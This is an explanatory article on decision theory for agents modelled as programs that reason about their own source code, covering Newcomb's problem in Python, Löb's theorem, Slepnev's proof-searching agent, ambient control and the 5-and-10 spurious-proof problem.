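# Decision theory for agents that reason about their own source code with limited computation

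## Agents and predictors as programs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts, given what it wants and what it believes about their results. Most of the subject places the agent outside its situation, comparing the results of its possible acts. One branch instead models the agent as a computer program inside a larger program, which also models everything around the agent, including anyone who tries to predict it. It asks what the agent program should output when it can read all of this code but has limited computing power to reason about it. The branch took shape from 2009 on, in online exchanges between Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov, Vladimir Slepnev and others. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, later took it up. Its standard test case is an older puzzle about prediction.

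### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast action 1. The agent knows all of this.

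| | Forecast: action 1 | Forecast: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (opaque box only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Action 2 (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower figure is $1,000 larger. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The forecast has already been made, so the act does not affect it, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, action 1 is worth 1,000,000p and action 2 is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so action 2 is worth $1,000 more for any p.

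An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the forecast calculates different expected payoffs. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, it expects $990,000 from action 1 and $11,000 from action 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for action 1, taking one box, is just that people who do so end up richer. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. Some maintain this even when the forecast is certain to be right, because the agent who took one box would still have had $1,000 more by taking two.

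Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends one box because of the logical consequences of the agent's output, rather than its causal effects or the evidence it provides. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagined an agent with access to its own source code S and asked what follows if S, given input X, returns Y instead of Z. The most immediate consequences are for other computations. Any program that calls S on X receives Y, and a program that never calls S may also be affected if it calls another routine that always gives the same output as S. Dai's agent traces these consequences as well as it can and returns the output whose consequences it prefers. If the predictor runs the agent's code or an equivalent program, then returning 1 logically implies that the opaque box is full.

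Dai's algorithm is also "updateless", meaning that it does not revise its probabilities based on what it observes before it chooses. The LessWrong forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the later wording, in which the best agent is the one with the best policy as judged by its prior beliefs. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to observations. Being updateless makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing relevant to the forecast before it chooses.

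### The problem as code

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the puzzle as a few lines of Python. The world program calls the agent program twice, once to fill the box and once to pay out. With the two roles spelled out, it might read:

```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
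```

Neither world() nor agent() takes any input, so each is a constant program, meaning that its code alone determines its output. Both calls to agent() run the same code and return the same number, so this predictor is perfect. Only two of the table's four outcomes are therefore possible, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

When the problem is written as a program, the theories disagree about which lines to edit. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version of CDT that represents the situation as a graph of causes, removes the links between the agent's action and its causes, and sets the action by hand. Here that means replacing the second call with 1 or 2 and leaving the first call alone, so 2 always pays $1,000 more. UDT lets both calls change together. CDT is right that the second call has no effect on the first, but the two calls never disagree in any run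 of world(), so half of the cases that CDT compares cannot occur.

The agent can't choose by running world() and looking at the result, because world() calls agent(), which would run world() again, without end. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, a commenter suggested a method that takes less computation. The agent replaces itself in the world program with a program that always returns 1, runs the world program, does the same with 2, and keeps the number that gives the better result. This works as long as the calls to the agent are explicit in the code. If the predictor contains a rewritten version of the agent, with different code and the same output, nothing marks where to make the substitution, and someone has to prove that the two versions agree. So the field mostly studies agents that search for proofs about code instead of running it.

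### How a program can contain its own text

An agent that reasons about world() needs the text of world(), which includes the text of agent(), which has to include the text of world(). This looks like an endless nest of copies. Programmers avoid it with a trick that goes by the name of quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The following two lines of Python print exactly themselves:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
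print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (the %r) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The \n stands for a line break, and %% becomes a single % in the output. The program contains instructions for producing a copy of itself rather than a finished copy.

A program can build its own text in the same way and then, besides printing it, do anything with it that it could do with any other text. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that this is possible in every general-purpose programming language. The template can also have room for a second program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its own environment, uses this to let an agent program and a world program refer to each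 other.

### Proofs about programs

A formal system consists of rules for writing statements, axioms, and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, ending with the theorem, in which each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The most common rule of inference, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Checking a proof requires no insight into its subject. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write the checking program in a few weeks. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

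The usual system in this field is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists in full, describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. To these PA adds induction, for every formula φ that the language can express:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for all numbers. PA's statements are only about numbers, but numbers can encode text, so PA can express statements about programs and about proofs, including its own proofs. If a program halts with some output, PA proves that it does.

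A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger condition. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent, by Gödel's theorem, stated next, but is not sound.

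The rest of the subject relies on two theorems. To state them, we write ⊢ P for "PA proves P", □P for the arithmetical statement that P has a proof in PA, and ⊥ for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. The consistency of PA is then the statement ¬□⊥.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. In particular, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

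By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. In Peano arithmetic (PA), if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P, where □P means "P is provable in PA". PA also proves the corresponding statement about itself: ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for those P that it also proves. This often seems wrong at first, because □P → P means only that if PA proves P, then P is true, and one might expect PA to prove that for every P. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Löb's in two lines. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem.

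The proof of Löb's theorem uses the logical counterpart of quining to construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then PA also proves that S is provable, and from the two together it proves P. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P. If PA also proves □P → P, then it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, so it also proves □S, and P follows.

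Let h() be a program that goes through all proofs in PA, shortest first, and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that h() returns 1. Löb's theorem implies that h() halts, although an endless search might seem equally consistent with its code. PA can prove from the code that if such a proof exists, h() will find it and return 1. This is □P → P, where P is "h() returns 1". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the proof exists and h() finds it. Leon Henkin posed the same puzzle without the program in 1952, when he asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, and Martin Löb answered him in 1955. LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, explains that the theorem keeps appearing in work on agents because this kind of self-reference arises whenever an algorithm treats its own output as one more fact about the world.

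### Two kinds of limit

The program h() has no limit on how long it may search. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the classical theorems assume unlimited resources for writing and checking proofs, while real systems have limited memory and speed. Writers in this field impose two different limits. One is on the number of computation steps a program may take. The other is a proof budget, which limits the length of the proofs it searches.

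The number of strings an agent program must check grows exponentially with the length of the proofs it searches for. With an alphabet of 256 characters, Fenner counts 65,536 strings of length two, and there are 256ⁿ of length n. A program that tries every string of 100 characters can find only very short proofs, yet the number of strings it must check has 241 digits.

A proof of what a program outputs can always copy the run step by step, in which case its length grows with the number of steps. Often a much shorter proof exists. A program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then returns 1 could not finish in any practical amount of time, yet a short proof by induction shows that it eventually halts and returns 1. Such a shortcut depends on a pattern that a general statement can capture. If a program scrambles a number a million times and returns the last digit, there may be no proof of the result much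 shorter than working through the million steps.

A short proof can still take a long time to find. Trying all strings of 100 characters takes far longer than counting to 10¹⁰⁰. An agent program that tries every string up to its proof limit of n characters runs for at least 256ⁿ steps, so a proof that reproduces the run step by step is far too long for the program's own search to find. The agent can prove something about its own output only if there is a shorter proof. Likewise, a predictor with less computing power than the agent cannot run the agent's code to the end, but it may still find a short proof of the result.

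### What the agent could have done

Since agent() takes no input, its code determines its only possible output before the run begins. Soares and Fallenstein ask which other actions a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment "could have taken" if it is going to select exactly one. They also ask what the world would look like if a deterministic part of it did something that it does not do.

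An agent that chooses by comparing results has to assign a utility to every action, including those it will never take. Suppose that agent() in fact returns 1. The statement "agent() returns 2" is then logically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half may be, so "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000" and "if agent() returns 2, world() returns a billion" are both true. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that is certain of its own action gives every other action probability zero, and Demski and Garrabrant note that calculating the expected utility of such an action then requires dividing zero by zero. Editing the code by hand gives a definite number, but for a different program, and CDT and UDT disagree about which calls to edit.

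## How an agent can control a program without inputs

Slepnev found that an agent can use ordinary if-then statements to compare its options if it acts only on statements it can prove within a limit.

### An agent that searches for proofs

The agent program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has the text of world(), its own text and a proof budget of N symbols. It checks every string of up to N symbols and picks out the proofs of statements of the following form, where A is 1 or 2 and U is a number:

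agent()==A implies world()==U

After the last string, it takes the statement with the largest U and returns the A in it. In outline:

```
def agent():
    action, utility = 2, -infinity
    for proof in proofs_up_to(N):
        if proof ends in "agent()==A implies world()==U" and U > utility:
            action, utility = A, U
    return action
```

The starting value of action matters only if the search finds nothing. Slepnev left that case open, suggesting a random action or zero. The outline uses 2 as the starting value, so the agent can return 1 only if it finds a proof. The agent never runs world() or itself, so it avoids the endless regress. It halts because the number of strings is finite.

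In Newcomb's problem the agent finds two short proofs, which go through world() line by line:

| Line of world() | Suppose agent()==1 | Suppose agent()==2 |
|---|---|---|
| forecast = agent() | forecast is 1 | forecast is 2 |
| opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0 | opaque is 1,000,000 | opaque is 0 |
| choice = agent() | choice is 1 | choice is 2 |
| return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000 | world() returns 1,000,000 | world() returns 1,000 |

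Both proofs use only the fact that two runs of the same constant program give the same output. Neither requires analyzing the code of agent(), so both take a few lines no matter how long the agent searches. If they are the only relevant proofs, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

### Why the best implication comes true

These might not be the only statements the agent can prove. If the agent returns 1, "agent()==2 implies world()==1,000,000,000" is true because its first half is false. A proof of that statement would still lead the agent to the wrong choice. The agent never finds such a proof, because it would then return 2, which would make the statement false.

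Let U* be the largest utility in any statement the agent proves, and A* the action in that statement. The agent returns A*, so the first half of the statement is true. If the proof system is sound, the whole statement is true, so world() returns U*. In Newcomb's problem, world() returns 1,000,000 if the agent returns 1, and 1,000 if it returns 2. The agent finds the short proof about action 1, so U* is at least 1,000,000. Since world() returns U* and can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, U* is 1,000,000 and the agent returns 1. If there were a proof within the budget that action 2 yields a billion, the agent would find it, return 2 and receive $1,000, so the system would have proved a falsehood.

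This argument only needs to assume that PA is consistent. Both programs halt, and PA proves the output of any program that halts, so if world() returned something other than U*, PA would prove two different outputs for it. The argument also applies beyond Newcomb's problem. Whenever the straightforward proof about the best action fits within the budget, the agent receives at least the utility in that proof. The argument depends on the agent comparing everything it finds. Proof-searching agents with other designs can reach a bad action by valid reasoning, as Slepnev (2012) showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

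The agent also can't find two different utilities for the same action, as long as it has some spare budget. A commenter on Slepnev's post explained why. Let a be the action the agent takes, u the utility it receives, and b the other action.

- Suppose the agent found two utilities for a. PA proves that the agent returns a, so it would also prove two different outputs for world(), and it would be inconsistent.
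- Suppose the agent found that b implies v and also that b implies w, where v and w differ. Together the two proofs show that "agent()==b" leads to a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines prove that b implies u + 1. The agent would rank b above a and return b, but by assumption it returns a.

The commenter's version leaves out the proof budget. A proof that combines two conflicting proofs is slightly longer than the two together, so if each takes up more than half of the budget, the agent could find both without finding the contradiction. Even then, the statement with the largest utility comes true.

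So an agent that has its own complete source code, and that in fact returns 1, still has a single definite figure for action 2. The agent can't use the same argument to conclude that it will return 1, and then derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes action 2, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. For all the agent can prove, a later string in the search might give a higher figure for action 2. If it did prove early in the search that it returns 1, it could go on to prove that action 2 yields a billion, and would then return 2. Some later agents have an explicit safeguard, the diagonal step, which makes an agent immediately take any action that it proves it will not take.

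Another commenter tried to write the whole decision as a set of axioms, including one that describes the agent as a maximizer: if the action A=a implies the utility W=w, and A=a′ implies a smaller W, then the agent does not choose a′. Together with the two implications of Newcomb's problem, this axiom implies A=1. But then A=2 is false, so A=2 implies W=1,000,000,000, and the same axiom rules out A=1. No agent can satisfy this axiom, because any action it doesn't take implies every utility, however large. Slepnev's agent maximizes only over the finite list of implications that it proves within N symbols.

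The protection also disappears when one program applies the method to another. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. An onlooker searches for proofs to find out which action would be best for this agent. PA proves that the agent never returns Med, so it also proves that returning Med implies a utility of 3. If the onlooker considers Med before High, it recommends Med. This recommendation has no effect on what the agent returns, so the claim that Med yields 3 is never tested.

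### The same predictor in different code

The two proofs in Newcomb's problem were easy because world() calls agent() by name in both places. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, asks what happens when it doesn't. An ordinary control problem comes with a control variable, such as the setting of a valve, and a formula for how the outcome depends on it. A constant program has no such variable. The calls to agent() may look like one, but anybody can replace them with the agent's code, and then there is nothing left to set. Nesov's next version of the problem makes this plainer:

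```
def world2():
    forecast = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The program agent2() always has the same output as agent() but need not otherwise resemble it. If the agent looks for itself in this code, it may find the one call to agent() and treat that call as its control variable. It then holds agent2() constant at some unknown value, and action 2 yields $1,000 more whatever that value is, as in CDT's argument. So the agent returns 2, agent2() also returns 2, and the agent receives $1,000. The agent arrives at CDT's recommendation here only because of how the code happened to be written.

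A third version makes the mistake even more tempting:

```
def world3(action):
    forecast = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    return opaque if action == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The problem statement now has a parameter for the agent's action. The forecast depends on the agent's decision as much as the parameter does, but the notation shows only the parameter. Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. The remedy is to define a constant program world3′() that returns world3(agent()), and then disregard the original parameter. Written out in full, world3′() is equivalent to world2(). The agent then has to work out from scratch how the result depends on its decision.

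A proof-searching agent can do this if it also proves that agent() and agent2() have the same output. If agent()==1, then agent2()==1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000, and world2() returns 1,000,000. If agent()==2, the same steps show that world2() returns 1,000. The agent gives no special treatment to the call that is visible in the code.

The difficulty now depends on how long it takes to prove that agent() and agent2() return the same output. If agent2() is a copy of agent() with the variables renamed, a line-by-line comparison is enough. If agent2() computes its output in an unrelated way, the shortest proof may exceed the budget. In that case, unless the agent can work out the forecast some other way, it cannot prove whether action 1 yields 1,000,000 or 0, and it falls back on its default. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) assigns the search for such equalities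 to a separate part of the agent.

### What proof search adds to substitution

When all the calls to the agent are visible, it takes much less computation to substitute each action for the calls and run the world program, as in the previous section. This requires two runs, while the proof search goes through at least 256ᴺ strings. When a commenter asked what the proof search added in such cases, Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much." The search does detect when world() calls an agent2() that provably returns the same value as the agent. The same objection came up under *Controlling Constant Programs*, where the reply was to look at world2().

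Slepnev's main defense was that the algorithm had another purpose, which was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider what would follow from its other options. Slepnev conceded that the algorithm was completely impractical, and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, rather than search for them. Checking a proof takes little computation, so this would avoid most of the work.

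Soares and Fallenstein see the ability to find hidden dependencies as the method's chief attraction. They compare it with drawing a graph that has a node for the agent's algorithm, where whoever draws the graph has to recognize every copy of the algorithm, including copies that are in another programming language or deliberately obscured. A proof about the outcome identifies the copies along the way. Their version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration.

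In one example, the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields 3 and finds none, because the copy always does the same as the agent. It then looks for a proof that some action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

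This version has no proof budget, so running it would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever halts. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action rather than a practical program. They see the method's need for a proof of an exact outcome as a more serious weakness. For example, if the opponent copies the agent only 80% of the time, at random, no action provably leads to any particular payoff.

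Substitution and proof search both assume that the world program responds only to what the agent returns. In the discussion with Slepnev, a commenter described three worlds: one inspects the agent's code and the intermediate steps of its run, another analyzes the handwriting in which the agent wrote a number, and the last uses only the number. Slepnev's guarantee applies to the last kind. No agent can do well in every world of a wider class, because a world program can always single out a particular agent's code and penalize it. Slepnev called a problem "fair" if the payoff depends on what the agent outputs and not on how its code arrives at the output. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the action. Slepnev considered the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma not fair in this sense, since to cooperate safely each player has to examine how the other reasons about it, as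 well as forecast the other's move. This difficulty disappears when the opponent is an exact copy, because world() then calls agent() twice.

### Moral arguments and ambient control

*Controlling Constant Programs* also offers a general account of what Slepnev's agent is doing. Some of the statements that an agent proves are calls for action: when it proves one of them, its rules make it perform a particular action. Nesov calls such a statement a moral argument. For world2(), one of them is:

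[agent()==1 ⇒ world2()==1000000] and [agent()==2 ⇒ world2()==1000]

This is a moral argument for action 1. The agent will take only one of the actions, so one of the two halves is only vacuously true, but the agent can't prove which. When it returns 1, it makes "agent()==1" true, and therefore "world2()==1000000" as well.

The agent controls the program through statements about its own decision. It usually can't infer whether "agent()==1" is true, but it can make the statement true or false as it likes. If it makes the statement true, it also makes true everything that provably follows from it. Nesov calls this influence ambient control, and the corresponding theory ambient decision theory. The control is "ambient" because the agent has influence wherever something follows from its decision, rather than from any one place in the world program. Part of the agent's task is to find where it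 has this influence.

An agent that controls a constant program in this way changes nothing, because the program's code already reflects the decision the agent will reach. According to a comment under Slepnev's post, an agent that proves "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and then returns 1 has in effect concluded that world()==1000000 was valid all along.

We can say that the agent controls the world, rather than the reverse, because the agent program selects its output by comparing what would follow from each option, and the world program does not. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer this direction, since the implication also runs from the world to the agent. From the code of world(), PA proves that if world() returns 1,000,000, then agent() returns 1.

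Nesov concludes that a decision problem needs to specify only the actual environment. Problem statements usually describe what would happen under each action and assign a utility to each of these possible worlds. In Nesov's account, the agent reconstructs the alternatives from the environment's definition, in the form of moral arguments, and needs to care only about the actual outcome.

### From a world program to a theory

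In October 2010 Nesov took this further and dropped the world program. The setting is now a formal theory, such as PA or the standard axioms of set theory, with two additional symbols: A for the agent's actual action and O for the actual outcome. Further axioms define both. If they come from the code of agent() and world(), the result is the same as before, and the moral arguments look like this:

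A=1 ⇒ O=1000000

The agent only proves things about O and never runs its definition, so the definition doesn't have to be a program. Any axioms that define O will do, and O may be a real number or an infinite set instead of a whole number.

The definition of A can also take any form, as long as it is correct. But the agent needs a separate list of possible actions in a form it can carry out directly, such as "1" and "2". The symbol A is not on the list, because "A=A implies O=O" is true but doesn't help the agent choose an action.

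An agent uses outcomes only to rank its options, so Nesov replaces O with a utility U and calls the axioms that define U the agent's preference. A preference defines a single fixed quantity rather than a table that rates possible worlds, although the agent can recover such a table from it. The agent looks for a function F for which it can prove that F(A)=U and can also prove the value of F(X) for each action X on its list. Without the second requirement, a function that always equals U would qualify, and the agent would learn nothing from it. Two functions that meet both requirements must agree about every possible action. If they disagreed about X, then A=X would imply two different utilities, which the earlier argument rules out.

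Once the agent has F, it only has to find the X that maximizes F(X). Textbook decision theory usually takes F as given, but in Nesov's framework most of the agent's work is finding F.

The agent has to find how the program's output, U, depends on the agent's action, A, without knowing the actual value of either. Suppose it knew early on that U=1000, and then proved that A=1 implies U=500. From A=1 it could derive that U is both 1,000 and 500, and therefore that U is 100,000. So it would choose action 1, and its theory would turn out to be inconsistent. A consistent agent with time left to search can therefore compare its options only while it does not know the actual outcome.

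### Timeless decision theory and mathematical intuition

Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization and traced the idea back through Nesov and Dai to the timeless decision theory (TDT) of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) explains the theory's starting point with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. Someone who knows the exact initial state of both has accounted for every physical cause they share. By the usual rules for causal graphs, any remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of uncertainty about the other. But anyone who sees 56,088 on Mars will expect 56,088 on Venus too. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the calculation's result, with arrows to both displays.

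TDT treats decisions the same way. The agent regards its choice as the result of an abstract computation, sets the node for that result to each possible action in turn, and follows the arrows. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows from that node lead to both the forecast and the choice, so the agent takes one box. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents this as an extension of decision theory over causal networks. *Decision theory* (Anna Salamon, 2009) describes three ways of using such networks to calculate what would happen if an agent acted differently, including TDT's.

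TDT still requires someone to draw the graph, and it handles world2() correctly only if that person already knows that agent2() belongs under the same node as agent(). *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory lacks rules for computations that depend on one another, or that reason about one another without running a full simulation, and agent2() may well be such a computation.

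In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai did without the graph. The agent has a list of world programs that it cares about. For each possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the ways in which those programs might run. The agent then returns the Y with the largest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the possible histories of the programs' runs and U(E) is the utility of each history. Finding the places where the agent has influence is the subroutine's job. Dai left open how it works, since nobody knew how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and described even the use of expected utility here as a placeholder.

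Slepnev's proof search does part of this job. It treats a utility as certain once it finds a proof, and otherwise gives no estimate. According to Nesov, Slepnev first wrote such an algorithm for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it was important because it showed that an agent can actually prove the moral arguments it needs.

### True statements that mislead

An obvious way to build Dai's subroutine is to let it assign probabilities to the same implications that Slepnev's agent tries to prove. If there are finitely many actions and utilities, the agent can ask for the probability of every combination and calculate an expected utility for each action. It then needs some way to tell a good subroutine from a bad one. Fallenstein, in a comment under Slepnev's post, recalled having once thought that one could score a subroutine by how much probability it gives to false statements. The comment contains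 a counterexample, with this world program:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose the subroutine gives a probability of 99% to both "agent()==1 implies world()==1" and "agent()==2 implies world()==5". The agent expects about 1 from action 1 and about 5 from action 2, so it returns 2 and receives 5, although it could have received 1,000. Both statements are true, the first vacuously because the agent does not return 1, and the second because world() returns 5. The subroutine has given a high probability only to true statements, so it scores well even though it led the agent to choose the worse action.

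A reply in the thread concluded that such a module can be both completely truthful and "evil", because making true statements is different from making provable ones. Slepnev's agent is safe in this example because it has a two-line proof that action 1 yields 1,000. It would choose another action only if it found a proof that the action yields more, and it would then actually receive that amount. A subroutine that gives probabilities instead of proofs does not guarantee this.

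Fallenstein noticed a milder form of the same gap in the proof-searching agent. Suppose the agent proves "agent()==1 implies world()==5" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000", and finds no proof of a higher value. Slepnev's argument guarantees that the agent returns 2 and that world() returns 1,000, but it doesn't establish any sense in which world() would have returned 5 if the agent had returned 1. Fallenstein doubted that this does any harm in practice, and could think of no world program in which the agent would intuitively fail to optimize, except those too complicated for the proofs to fit the budget.

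Another commenter proposed a compromise between proof and guesswork for such cases. The agent would look for proofs of "X and agent()==A implies world()==U", where X is any unproved assumption. It would then average the utilities for each action, giving more weight to utilities derived from shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be a falsehood such as 0 = 1, which is very short and implies every utility for every action.

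## Valid proofs that recommend the worse action

Fallenstein's example involved a module that misled an agent by giving high probabilities to true statements. Requiring a proof for every statement is not enough to prevent this, because an agent can take the worse of two actions because of a true statement that it has proved.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and nothing else is at stake. Demski and Garrabrant use two programs to show how this can go wrong. In outline:

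```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    for proof in proofs_up_to(N):
        if proof ends in "(A()==5 implies U()==x) and (A()==10 implies U()==y)" and x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $10 unless it proves that the $5 is worth more. If the proof budget is large enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

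Let F be the statement "A()==5 implies U()==5, and A()==10 implies U()==0". If the agent takes the $5, then F is true: the first half describes what happens, and the second half holds because "A()==10" is false. F is also one of the statements that make the agent take the $5. So by taking the $5 the agent makes its own justification true. This circle doesn't yet show that the agent takes the $5, since it might equally well take the $10 and F be false. Löb's theorem settles the matter:

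1. Suppose PA proves F.
2. The agent's search then reaches either this proof or an earlier one with x > y. Either way it returns 5.
3. So U() returns 5 and "A()==10" is false, which makes both halves of F true.
4. These steps use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. It proves "if F is provable, then F".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

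With a proof budget, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs.

Since U() returns 10 whenever the agent takes the $10, "A()==10 implies U()==0" is equivalent to "the agent doesn't take the $10". The agent's rule therefore amounts to "take the $5 if there is a proof that you take the $5". The program h() in the first section has the same structure: it returns 1 once it finds a proof that it returns 1. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* shows the fault more clearly with an agent that can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and by Löb's theorem it does. Both agents wrongly treat a proof that they will do something as a reason to do it. This mistake is harder to see in the 5-and-10 problem because the agent compares x and y.

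More thought does not correct the mistake. The agent expects $5 and receives $5, and it never sees what it would have received by taking the other bill. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person can also have absurd beliefs about an option they reject, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". Such beliefs do no harm as long as the rejected option is worse.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2 because the agent might first find a proof that the $10 is better and stop there. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that its own proof system is consistent. The objection doesn't apply to the agent above, because only a proof in favor of the $5 stops its search, but it does matter for an agent that acts on whichever comparison it proves first. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default.

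Realistic agents will rarely be able to prove that an action is the best of all, so a natural design is to give them a default action that they depart from only when they can prove that another is better. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, compares several designs. An agent that accepts any action with a provable utility of at least 7, say, is safe, because it has to prove something only about the action it then takes, and that statement can't be vacuous. An agent that compares actions, as one with a default does, also relies on a statement about an action it doesn't take, and that statement can be vacuous. If its default is to take the $10, it can prove that taking the $10 yields 1, take the $5 instead, and so make the statement vacuously true.

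### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action has some consequence, but the statement it proves is true only because the agent does not take the action, or because acting on the proof makes it true. In March 2012, Slepnev credited Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another forum member had asked for a formal example, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gave one.

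Slepnev had earlier suggested that a practical agent might accept proofs from elsewhere and only check them. The agent in the example works this way. It receives a proof P, and if P is a valid proof that some action a is best, it returns a. Otherwise it solves the problem by its own means. The obvious way to write this fails, because P would have to contain a statement about A(P), and so would have to contain its own full text along with more text. Slepnev therefore has another program, Q, produce the proof, so that the proof can refer to Q() instead:

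```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    for a in actions:
        if P is a valid proof of "A(Q())==a implies U()==u, and A(Q())!=a implies U()<=u" for some u:
            return a
    return own_choice()
```

Action 1 yields a utility of 5 and any other action yields 10, so the agent A should take action 2. The statement that A requires before it acts gives the utility of action a and an upper bound on the utility of every other action, which makes it stricter than the implications in Slepnev's 2010 algorithm.

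Q goes through all proofs in search of one particular statement, X, and returns the first proof of it:

A(Q())==1 implies U()==5, and A(Q())!=1 implies U()<=5

X mentions Q, and Q's code contains X, which quining makes possible. If PA did not prove X, Q would search forever. But PA does prove X, for the following reason:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q tries every proof in turn, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
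2. A checks what Q returned. It is a valid proof of a statement of the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so A returns 1.
3. U() therefore returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because A(Q()) is 1.
4. PA can formalize steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

So Q returns a proof, A accepts it, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. PA has proved nothing false. The claim that every other action yields at most 5 would be false if the agent took one of them, but it takes action 1.

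Slepnev concluded that an agent can't safely use just any proof searcher, even one that returns only valid proofs, because valid proofs can make the agent choose arbitrary actions even if it checks every line. The same goes for Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine.

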